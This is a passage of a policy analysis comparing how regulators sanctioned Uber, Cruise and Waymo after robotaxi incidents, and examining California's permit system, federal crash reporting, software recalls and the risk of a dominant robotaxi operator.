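Ducey's suspension applied only to Uber, and Waymo carried on in the Phoenix suburbs. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) reported that California allowed Waymo to test cars with nobody inside seven months after Herzberg's death. No other company had that permission yet. Waymo received it even though one of its minivans had crashed in June after the safety driver fell asleep and accidentally turned off the software. The public distinguished less between companies, and in AAA's surveys fear of self-driving cars in general rose around the time of the Uber crash. A careful company can evidently keep its permits after a rival's disaster but still lose some of the public's trust.

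### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise also expanded in stages at first. In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed it to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 mph. On August 10, 2023, the commission let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. Cruise was then running about 100 cars by day and 300 at night. It was moving into several other cities, and General Motors hoped it would bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025.

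A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

On October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a downtown street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

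Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the ADS had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact and therefore pulled the car out of traffic, which would usually have been sensible after a side impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have stayed put to investigate.

Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. The DMV says Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. It says it learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full recording only on October 13. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

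The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Cruise's staff meant to let the video "speak for itself," but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The lawyers blamed bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

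Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. It later agreed to pay settlements of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the CPUC. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

These penalties came to about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. California State Assembly staff note that it lost both of its driverless permits, though it could still test in the state with a human driver. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days after the suspension. It recalled 950 cars in early November, its chief executive resigned later that month, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

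General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, saying that expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. The decision was partly commercial and might have come even without Cruise's earlier failures. Its experience with Cruise led General Motors to conclude that taxis were the wrong place to start, and it turned to automated driving for privately owned cars.

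### Waymo on the freeways, 2026

Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for five months when its cars began driving into closed work zones. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* recounts the events from the company's federal filing. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where crews were working.

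One passenger posted an account of such a ride the next day. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him as saying that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police while he "felt utterly helpless."

In May, Waymo then halted freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Miami. It said it had limited freeway driving voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators, according to Self Driving Cars 360's *Waymo restricts freeway rides after robotaxis enter work zones*. Phoenix still had freeway service until then, despite six incidents there in April. If Waymo had stopped all freeway driving in April, it would have avoided the seven incidents in the Bay Area.

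In June, Waymo recalled the software. A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and doesn't require anyone to bring in a car. NHTSA (2026) counted 3,871 affected systems, all of them Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. The defect could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue "driving at speed." Waymo began installing a fix on June 16, and its cars started returning to freeways in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

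California also let Waymo keep growing elsewhere. On August 14, CPUC (2026) responded to the company's request to carry passengers in more of the state and in its new Ojai vehicle. Waymo needed the commission's approval to open in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The public was riding there by September. So the first set of freeway incidents interrupted Waymo's freeway service for about two months and did little to slow its expansion on city streets.

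On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, weaving across the lanes to slow everyone behind them, when a Waymo tried to get past. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, writes that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A video spread widely.

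The California DMV says that on November 11 it barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The public found out on November 17, so news reports give different impressions of when the state acted. The department's statement, quoted in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. Waymo's taxi service can continue on surface streets.

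The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety," according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It cited repeated entry into construction zones occupied by workers, vehicles and equipment. A DMV spokesman said the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo describes its spring restrictions as voluntary. The DMV's wording doesn't specify who imposed them, and both accounts could be true if Waymo stopped first and the state then held it to that decision.

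Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets, but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On November 20, it announced two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars not staying stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Each covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, including those with the newer sixth-generation ADS. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before it filed the recall.

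| | Spring 2026 | Fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries into closed freeway areas | 13 between April 11 and May 18 | 11 between October 1 and November 9 |
| First to take the cars off freeways | Waymo, by its own account | California's DMV |
| Cars in the freeway recall | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Remedy | New software from June 16 | Keeping cars off freeways while Waymo works on a fix |
| Return to freeways | From late July | No date |

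The fall figures come from Rivers. Three of the 11 incidents happened on November 9, after the Burlingame incident and the encounter with the Highway Patrol. In May, Waymo stopped freeway rides within days, but in the fall its cars were still on freeways when the state intervened.

The two counts suggest that the June fix did not solve the problem, but they can't show how much it helped, because Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage. If its cars drove twice as far on freeways in the fall as in the spring, the rate per mile fell by about 60%. The fall recall also covers closed lanes in general, while the June one covered construction zones. Even so, 11 episodes in 40 days make it hard to accept Waymo's description of them as "largely isolated incidents," reported in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

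The restriction was still in force in early December. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their permitted operational design domain (ODD). The DMV will then decide whether they can return, but has given no timetable. As of November 30, Waymo was still working on the fix for closed lanes.

### School buses, floodwater and a child in Santa Monica

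Waymo had several other failures in the same period, none of which cost it a whole category of road in California.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already updated every car by the time it filed. But Austin's school district had reported five more violations in November, after Waymo told it that software updates had fixed the problem. Waymo's cars had therefore repeated a dangerous mistake after a fix even before the freeway incidents.

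The flood recall went more smoothly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch it could not safely cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit. The defect was that a car might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road but then drive into it anyway. Waymo changed how it operated its cars the same day and reported the defect on May 1. The recall covered 3,791 systems (NHTSA, 2026).

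The most serious of these events for the person involved took place in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school at drop-off time. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that it contacted NHTSA the same day and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Using a model, it estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been driving more cautiously so close to a school. The question is reasonable even if Waymo's figures are right, because a careful driver might have slowed down earlier.

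### What each company lost

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo's freeway driving, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | One death | One severe injury | No reported injuries or collisions |
| Dealings with regulators | No finding that it hid the crash | Left out the dragging | Says it reported the spring incidents and limited itself |
| Official response | Arizona suspended all its testing | California suspended all its driverless driving | California banned its driverless cars from freeways |
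| What the company could still do | Test in other states | Test in California with a driver | Carry passengers on surface streets |
| Outcome | Gave up the unit in 2020 | Lost its funding in 2024 | Over half a million rides a week, with freeways still closed to it |

Waymo's setback was much less severe than Cruise's. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, and it could still serve all five on slower roads. Some trips will now take much longer, particularly to airports, so it will probably lose some customers. But it still has revenue and is still collecting driving data, while Cruise had neither passengers nor driverless miles after October 2023.

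The comparison with Uber is less direct. Uber had no driverless service to lose, and a governor, rather than a specialist agency, suspended its testing. Arizona had also required very little of Uber beforehand, which the NTSB criticized. Because the state had few conditions to tighten, a complete stop may have been the obvious response.

### Harm, candor and something to fall back on

The simplest explanation for the different sanctions is the severity of harm. Uber's car killed someone, Cruise's badly injured someone, and Waymo's cars on the freeways hurt nobody. Cruise's crash was also unusually disturbing because the car caused more injury during a maneuver meant to improve safety. People prone to betrayal aversion would find that especially hard to forgive.

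But injuries can't be the whole explanation. Waymo kept its permits unchanged after one of its cars hurt a child in Santa Monica, yet it lost freeway access even though its cars had hurt nobody on freeways. The DMV seems to have responded to the harm that further incidents could cause, which makes sense because a car at freeway speed can easily kill a worker on foot.

The lack of injuries so far is also weak evidence that driving into closed lanes is safe enough, because Waymo reported only 24 entries in the two periods. If each entry had a one-in-ten chance of injuring somebody, there would still be about an 8% chance of no injuries in all 24. If the risk were one in a hundred, that chance would be 79%.

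A lack of candor with regulators best explains why Cruise lost its permits. The DMV knew on October 3 that a Cruise car had been involved in a crash that badly injured a pedestrian, but it let the company keep operating. It suspended the permits only after seeing the rest of the video. If the injury alone had been enough for a suspension, the DMV could have acted three weeks earlier.

This isn't conclusive, because the DMV learned from the full video both that Cruise had not told it everything and that the car had driven off with a person underneath. An honest company might have lost its permits for what the car did, though probably for less time. Regulators depend heavily on a company's own data to decide whether a fix works, and after Cruise's conduct, the DMV had little reason to rely on the company's next set of data.

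Waymo's candor is harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from Waymo. A "voluntary" recall is also less generous than it sounds, since federal rules require a manufacturer to report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. Waymo reported the freeway defect 53 days after its committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents, compared with 11 days for the flood. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as a more complicated fault that took longer to understand. Waymo was open about the spring incidents but still lost its freeway permission in November.

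Adding roads and conditions separately may also have limited Waymo's loss. The company had years of driverless experience on city streets before it took ordinary passengers onto freeways. When the freeway service failed, the DMV could remove it and leave the rest of the business running. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) shows that the state already writes permits this way. The state approved Mercedes on freeways at up to 40 mph in daytime, and the delivery company Nuro on streets at 25 to 35 mph.

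This works only if the fault is confined to the part of the service that the regulator removes. Problems with closed freeway lanes occur mostly on freeways. Cruise's software could misclassify a collision on any street at any hour, so sending the company back to its old nighttime service would not have removed the danger. The DMV had tried a partial restriction in August, when it halved Cruise's fleet. After October, a smaller fleet would have had fewer such crashes, but each car would have been just as likely to drag someone. Uber's failure to recognize a pedestrian was not confined to one part of its service either.

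Waymo's freeway fault may not be entirely limited to freeways either. The hand-signal recall concerned police directing traffic at intersections, which are on the surface streets where Waymo still operates. If Waymo had not fixed this quickly, the DMV would have had a reason to go further.

### Why three cases can't separate the explanations

Waymo had hurt nobody, had apparently told regulators more than Cruise had, and had a service to fall back on. Any one or combination of these could explain why it received a lighter sanction than Cruise. No regulator found that Uber had hidden anything, yet it lost all of its testing in Arizona, so a company can face a complete ban without misleading anyone. But one of Uber's cars had also killed someone, and the company had nothing to fall back on, and it is impossible to say which of those mattered more.

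A more informative case would be a company that killed a pedestrian, disclosed everything at once, and had a fault confined to one type of road. Harm would look decisive if that company lost its whole service, but less important than candor and modularity if it kept service on other roads. A company that hid a minor incident in which nobody was hurt would also be informative, but none of these three companies fits either description.

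California's rules also changed between the Cruise and Waymo cases. In April 2026, the state adopted new rules that the California DMV described as strengthening its oversight and enforcement. By 2026, Waymo also had hundreds of thousands of weekly passengers in the state. Officials may have been reluctant to upset them by stopping the service, in which case Waymo's size protected it rather than its caution.

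What eventually happened to the companies is even weaker evidence about regulators. Uber and General Motors both chose to stop funding self-driving technology that was losing a lot of money. Alphabet loses money on its smaller businesses too, but has been willing to keep going. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) treats Cruise as an example of how quickly one safety incident can derail a business. That is true, but a richer or more patient owner might have waited for Cruise to regain its permits.

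Cruise's suspension was probably so complete and lasted so long because of the harm done and the company's lack of candor. Waymo's was probably limited to freeways because its freeway service could be restricted separately from its service on city streets. Only the last of these reasons has much to do with staged rollout. If Waymo had begun with freeways and added city streets later, as a developer might if it thought freeways were easier, the same restriction would have closed most of its business. Because it had started with slower streets, it had a large service to go back to. That is a benefit of its approach, even if the DMV gave it no credit for having been careful.

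### A less flattering reading of the Waymo case

The events of 2026 can also count against premise 5. Despite Waymo's long preparation for freeways, its cars drove into construction zones 13 times in less than six weeks. The company paused, changed the software, filed a recall and returned gradually, as a company is supposed to do in a staged rollout. Within about three months of that return, the cars were making similar mistakes again.

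So the stages did not produce the evidence that Waymo needed. In its reviews before the July return, Waymo must have concluded that the new software was safe enough, and it was wrong or at least too confident. Construction closures are hard to test because crews rearrange the cones and signs from night to night, so no map stays current. But any company planning to operate on American freeways should expect to meet them constantly.

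Waymo's excellent crash record did not prevent the restriction either. The company responded by emphasizing that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A supporter of robotaxis could fairly complain that the state applied a stricter standard to Waymo than to human drivers. Around 900 people a year die in American work-zone crashes, nearly all involving human drivers, and no state has responded by banning human drivers from its freeways.

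That complaint is only partly convincing. A state can't take every careless driver off the freeway before they reach a construction zone, but it can remove a fleet with a known fault. The DMV restricted freeway driving in response to two rounds of the same dangerous behavior, and it did not have to reject Waymo's crash record to do so, since that record covers only surface streets.

The restriction could still make travel less safe. Passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now take an Uber, or spend longer on city streets, where human drivers have more injury crashes per mile. Without Waymo's freeway mileage and crash counts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the restriction prevents more harm than it causes. Waymo could improve its case by publishing those figures, along with every closed-lane entry and the software version involved. The DMV could then see whether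 the incidents had become rarer per mile, and Waymo would have a freeway record to support any claim that it is cautious.

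## Regulating one operator instead of many car owners

California's DMV took Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways by changing one company's permit. Premise 4 is that such control makes robotaxis easier to permit than privately owned cars, because officials deal with a single operator that can limit or stop every car it runs. This is largely right, but much of the advantage doesn't depend on who owns the cars. A carmaker that updates its customers' software is also a single company, and many of the same rules could apply to it. Relying on one operator also becomes riskier as the operator grows, because a city may come to depend on it.

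### Why officials find fleets easier

In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Walker Smith and Wansley argue that many problems of car travel have well-known remedies, including higher insurance minimums, fuel taxes that reflect pollution, and consistent automated enforcement of traffic law. Politicians rarely impose them, because about 92% of American households have a motor vehicle and would feel the cost. A few fleet owners put up less resistance, or at least a different kind, and they can hire people to deal with complicated rules.

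Insurance is a good example. South Carolina requires motorists to carry $25,000 of coverage for one person's injuries. California won't let a company test an automated vehicle until it proves it can pay a $5 million judgment, 200 times as much. Walker Smith and Wansley want much higher minimums for everybody, but states have found it easier to start with automated driving.

They also expect fleets to stay newer than private cars and to be better maintained. Inspection should be easier too, because an inspector can check hundreds of robotaxis at one depot, while private cars are spread across millions of homes.

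Walker Smith and Wansley warn that if a rule burdens only robotaxis, because they are easy to regulate, some people will go back to driving. San Francisco, for example, taxes rides in Ubers, Lyfts and robotaxis at 1.5% of the fare in an electric car and up to 3.25% for a solo ride in a gasoline one, but it doesn't tax people who make the same trip in their own car. Walker Smith and Wansley would therefore apply such charges to all forms of travel where possible, and single out robotaxis only as a last resort.

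A small number of companies can also resist regulation effectively. When officials tried to restrict Uber and Lyft, the companies urged customers to lobby their state representatives, and many states adopted rules that bypassed the cities. Waymo could try the same thing, so any advantage of regulating one company instead of millions of motorists may disappear once that company has millions of customers.

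### Who answers for a crash

Suppose a car with an ADS hits a cyclist on a wet evening because dirt has covered a camera. If the car is a robotaxi, the operator chose the software, was supposed to clean the camera, and decided to run the service in the rain. It can dispute how much it owes but can't blame the passenger. If the car is privately owned, the manufacturer may argue that the owner ignored a warning to clean the camera, and the owner may reply that the car should have refused to drive itself. The cyclist then has to find out who is right, probably using data held by the manufacturer.

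Responsibility for a robotaxi is sometimes split among several companies. Waymo buys its vehicles from other companies, and in Austin and Atlanta, Uber manages cleaning and repairs. If a dirty camera contributes to a crash there, the companies might dispute which of them is liable to the injured person. But they can divide the cost by contract, and a state can require one of them to take responsibility for the whole service as a condition of its permit.

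With Level 2 cars, the blame often falls on the owner. In March 2026, the NTSB blamed two fatal crashes on drivers who had relied too heavily on such systems, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The board also recommended safety regulations for the systems themselves.

Legislation can fix part of the problem for personal automated cars. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the company behind an authorized self-driving car is responsible for how the car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for it. A British law from 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, including an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. The victim no longer has to work out whom to sue, but the owner still shares responsibility for upkeep, which a robotaxi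 passenger does not.

### California's two permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether its cars may drive themselves, and the CPUC decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

The DMV issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment. Since April 2026, companies have had to complete both kinds of testing before applying to deploy ordinary-sized cars. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, but only six had ever received a permit for driverless testing.

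The CPUC then asks for a passenger safety plan. The company has to explain how it will protect riders from each other and from people outside the car, how riders will find the right car and get out safely, and how they can reach remote staff or complain. Once it starts charging fares, it must submit data on every ride and ride request, including the miles its cars drive empty on the way to a pickup.

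The DMV's permits can work for private cars. Mercedes received one for cars its customers own, and the DMV could presumably restrict it as it restricted Waymo's. Mercedes would then have to switch off the feature on the restricted roads. But its customers would lose something they had paid for, whereas a Waymo passenger gets a slower ride. A regulator could expect many more complaints, and a carmaker might have to refund thousands of people.

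The CPUC's rules don't cover privately owned automated cars, because their owners aren't selling rides. If an owner sent their car home empty every morning to avoid paying for parking, the CPUC would have no record of those miles.

Even among taxi services, a permit system doesn't cover every company. Tesla stays outside the driverless rules in the Bay Area by keeping human drivers in its cars. States can also require very little. Arizona requires a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that the vehicles meet certain requirements, including the ability to obey traffic law. Its regulators deal with the same few operators as California's but learn much less from them. Walker Smith and Wansley write that Arizona kept its general approach to safety even after Uber's fatal crash.

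### Tickets, emergency calls and orders to leave

California DMV rules adopted in April 2026 give police, firefighters and regulators new ways to deal with companies that operate driverless cars.

| Tool | What it requires of a robotaxi company | Would it work on personal automated cars? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Pass a police notice of a traffic violation to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury | Yes, if police can establish that the ADS was driving |
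| Emergency line | Answer police and firefighters within 30 seconds | Yes, but the carmaker would need staff for as long as its cars stayed on the road |
| Emergency geofence | Direct cars to leave an area within two minutes of a message from local officials | Partly, since owners may live there or take the wheel |
| Targeted restriction | Accept limits on fleet size, location, road type, speed, hours or weather | Yes for roads and weather, but the DMV could hardly cap the use of cars already sold |

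Police have been able to issue the notices since July 1, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notices have much less force than an ordinary ticket. California State Assembly staff note that the rules set no penalty, while a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose their license. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the company has to send it to the DMV. Police don't have to send a copy, so the DMV may not know if a company fails to pass one on. Requiring police to send the DMV a copy would be an easy improvement.

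The rule on answering calls responds to a failure during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Under the new rule, Waymo needs enough staff for a night like that, far more than ordinary demand would justify.

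An order to leave the area would have helped less, because a car stuck at a dark intersection may be unable to drive away. Companies must therefore also explain to emergency crews how to move a car themselves.

The power to impose targeted restrictions may matter most. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV's only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit, and Cruise's agreement to halve its fleet in August 2023 was voluntary. By November 2026, the DMV could modify Waymo's permit and leave its city service running, which is another reason Waymo's sanction was narrower than Cruise's.

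### Crash reports without miles

The SGO requires named companies to report crashes in which an ADS or Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the current deadlines. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies to a crash that leads to a tow. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly.

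The SGO already covers privately owned cars by requiring manufacturers, not individual owners, to report crashes. But a carmaker may not know that a car it sold has crashed, particularly if the car can't send data and the owner tells nobody. A robotaxi company will nearly always know when one of its cars has crashed, so the SGO probably works better for fleets.

Crash reporting leads to action. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which operates automated cars in Texas, after reviewing crash reports and video. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety work.

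The order is much less useful for comparing companies, because it doesn't require them to report mileage. That is why IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Even the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, told NHTSA that data without mileage or vehicle numbers have limited value. It was objecting to the burden of reporting, but its point is also a good argument for requiring mileage. This should add little work for robotaxi operators, since they must already know how far their cars go.

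NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, but it can miss important ones. A crash requires a physical impact, so Waymo's 24 entries into closed freeway areas, none of which caused a reported collision, would not have needed SGO reports. An early-warning system should detect an ADS that repeatedly drives past cones at 60 mph, even if it hits no one. Some commenters wanted the order to cover near misses, but NHTSA declined because of the extra burden.

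In 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some crashes with $1,000 of damage or less. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and another car taps its bumper, the company may no longer have to report it. NHTSA says that minor crashes seldom help its investigations, and it still gets reports of more serious crashes involving stopped cars. The change is reasonable for finding defects, but it makes crash counts harder to compare over time.

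California requires companies to report mileage, but there is no national requirement. The state's April 2026 rules require companies to report miles and crashes to the DMV under every kind of permit, including deployment permits, which previously required neither. Companies must also report system failures and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a planned federal rule that might add mileage and fleet sizes, but NHTSA had not proposed it as of late May 2026. Without that data, officials in Texas or Florida can't rely on federal reports to tell whether a company is crashing more often or just driving more. This complicates premise 4, because one operator could easily supply the evidence a regulator needs, but the federal government hasn't asked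 for it.

### Software recalls

In many recalls, NHTSA investigates, the company hands over data, and the two negotiate a remedy. The company then declares a defect and changes its software.

Connected private cars can get new software as easily as fleet cars can. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled software that let its cars roll through stop signs. The fleet's advantage is greater when the fault is in a sensor or other hardware, because the operator can send every affected car to a mechanic. Private owners often ignore recall letters, which is presumably why one of the bills before Congress would require NHTSA to study how to get more recalled cars repaired.

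A fleet operator can also keep its cars in the depot until a fix is ready, though Waymo's return to the freeways in July 2026 showed that the fix may not work.

### What Washington has changed

US federal vehicle standards cover things like brakes, lights and windshields, so a Waymo built from an ordinary car with a steering wheel generally needs no federal exemption, regardless of how it drives. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet these standards, whereas European regulators check a vehicle before it goes on sale.

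Zoox needs an exemption because its vehicles have no manual controls. Its first, in August 2025, let it demonstrate the vehicles but not charge for rides. It then asked for relief from parts of eight standards. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (July 2026) reported that Zoox had received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Such exemptions are temporary and cover a limited number of vehicles, so they suit a company running one fleet better than a carmaker that wants to sell to the public.

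NHTSA is also rewriting the standards so that fewer companies will need exemptions. In the first half of 2026, it proposed dropping requirements that make sense only for a human driver, such as the requirement for hand or foot brake controls. The brakes would still have to stop the car within the same distance. Covington notes that NHTSA treats whether an ADS brakes at the right moment as a separate question. No federal standard covered the timing of that braking when Walker Smith and Wansley wrote. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

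Congress was considering several bills in late June. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and would let developers remove manual controls. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give NHTSA one year to decide on each exemption request. A House committee had approved a third bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which covers automated trucks and would let a federal agency override some state rules. A similar provision for robotaxis would matter a great deal, because California holds the power to take Waymo off freeways.

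### Why a safe car may still not get permission

A city can oppose robotaxis even if it accepts that they injure fewer people. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to reject Waymo's request to charge for rides throughout the city. It cited 911 calls about cars blocking traffic, sometimes for hours and often on streets with buses or bike lanes. The state, not the city, had the authority to decide, and the CPUC approved the service that August.

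San Francisco was still trying three years later. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes public scrutiny of the cars after traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during the power cut. A lower crash rate doesn't resolve complaints about traffic, because Waymo's empty cars take up road space however safely the ADS drives them.

Elsewhere, officials have insisted on keeping a person in the car. New York City issued Waymo a testing permit in August 2025 for up to eight cars, each with a specialist behind the wheel. In Boston, city councilors proposed an ordinance that year to require a human safety operator in automated vehicles. Drivers' groups and unions supported such rules because a robotaxi removes the driver's income, however safe it is. In New York, about 75% to 80% of the base fare for an Uber or Lyft goes to the driver, who has to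 pay for the car out of it.

Operators can reply that robotaxis create other jobs. Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle in late 2023. But the new jobs needn't go to the same people, or even to the same country. Waymo's chief safety officer testified that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). California accepts a foreign driver's license for this work.

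Replacing hired drivers has a political disadvantage. The drivers who serve as a helpful standard of comparison in Premise 2 may also organize against the company when it applies for a permit. A personal automated car mostly replaces its owner's unpaid driving, so it gives unions a less direct reason to object.

Robotaxis also have organized supporters. NHTSA received more than a hundred comments on Zoox's exemption. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability groups backed it, while organized labor criticized it. People who can't drive may gain more from the service than crash statistics show.

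Regulation may win some people over. The California State Assembly paper cites a 2026 poll in which 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The poll comes from a group that advocates stricter road safety laws and so has an interest in that answer, and people may not react to real rules the way they say they would in a poll. Still, the result suggests that strict rules could help companies expand.

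Britain gives local authorities more power than California does. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a company that wants to run a taxi-like service needs a national permit and the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority. The government said in 2025 that it would bring forward pilots of commercial services to spring 2026, before the whole Act takes effect. If San Francisco had been able to withhold consent in 2023, it could have bargained over blocked streets before the service began. But a local authority could also use this power to keep out a safer service and protect its existing taxi drivers. In both systems, approval depends on more than crash data.

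### When the operator becomes too important to stop

The strongest reason to doubt premise 4 is that a single, convenient operator may gain power over both riders and regulators. Walker Smith and Wansley think the market could easily become a monopoly. Developing an ADS costs billions before the first fare, and a larger network has fewer empty miles because the next passenger is usually closer. In late 2025, Waymo had 22% of the ride-hailing market for trips within San Francisco.

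If the DMV suspended Waymo at that share, other services would have to carry about 28% more trips, and riders would face longer waits and higher fares for a while. If Waymo had 80%, the others would have to carry five times as many trips as before, and many of their drivers would probably have found other work by then. The DMV could still legally ground the fleet, but doing so would leave a large part of the city without rides.

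Riders could become dependent too. Imagine two neighbors who want the same trip at the same time. One owns a car, so she will pay no more than $12. The other has sold his and would pay $30. A company with no competitors could work this out from their past choices and charge each accordingly. People who expect this would be foolish to give up their cars. To prevent it, Walker Smith and Wansley propose requiring companies to report every fare to a regulator and banning them from using a rider's history to set prices. Fares could still rise with demand, but the two neighbors would pay the same.

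A monopolist could get around that rule by charging more in neighborhoods where few people own cars, so the paper suggests limiting how finely a company can divide its pricing areas. The company could also raise every fare at once. To deter that, the paper suggests that legislators give regulators the power to set fares, in the hope that they would not have to use it.

Their first choice is competition, so they would let any company that passes the safety review enter the market and run as many cars as it likes. Riders could cancel a subscription at any time and get back the unused part of the fee, which would make it easier to try a newcomer that covered only part of the city. Regulators might also require a dominant company to offer its rides through other companies' apps. These measures would work best if governments adopted them early, while the dominant company still had limited political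 influence.

Emergencies need separate rules, because a company has little reason to own cars that it would need only during a hurricane. Under the proposed plan, officials would decide how many vehicles an evacuation requires and divide the responsibility among operators by market share, perhaps with a subsidy. Companies would also join drills that included failed communications and police directing traffic by hand. Waymo's two November recalls and its trouble during the San Francisco power outage suggest that such drills would find real problems.

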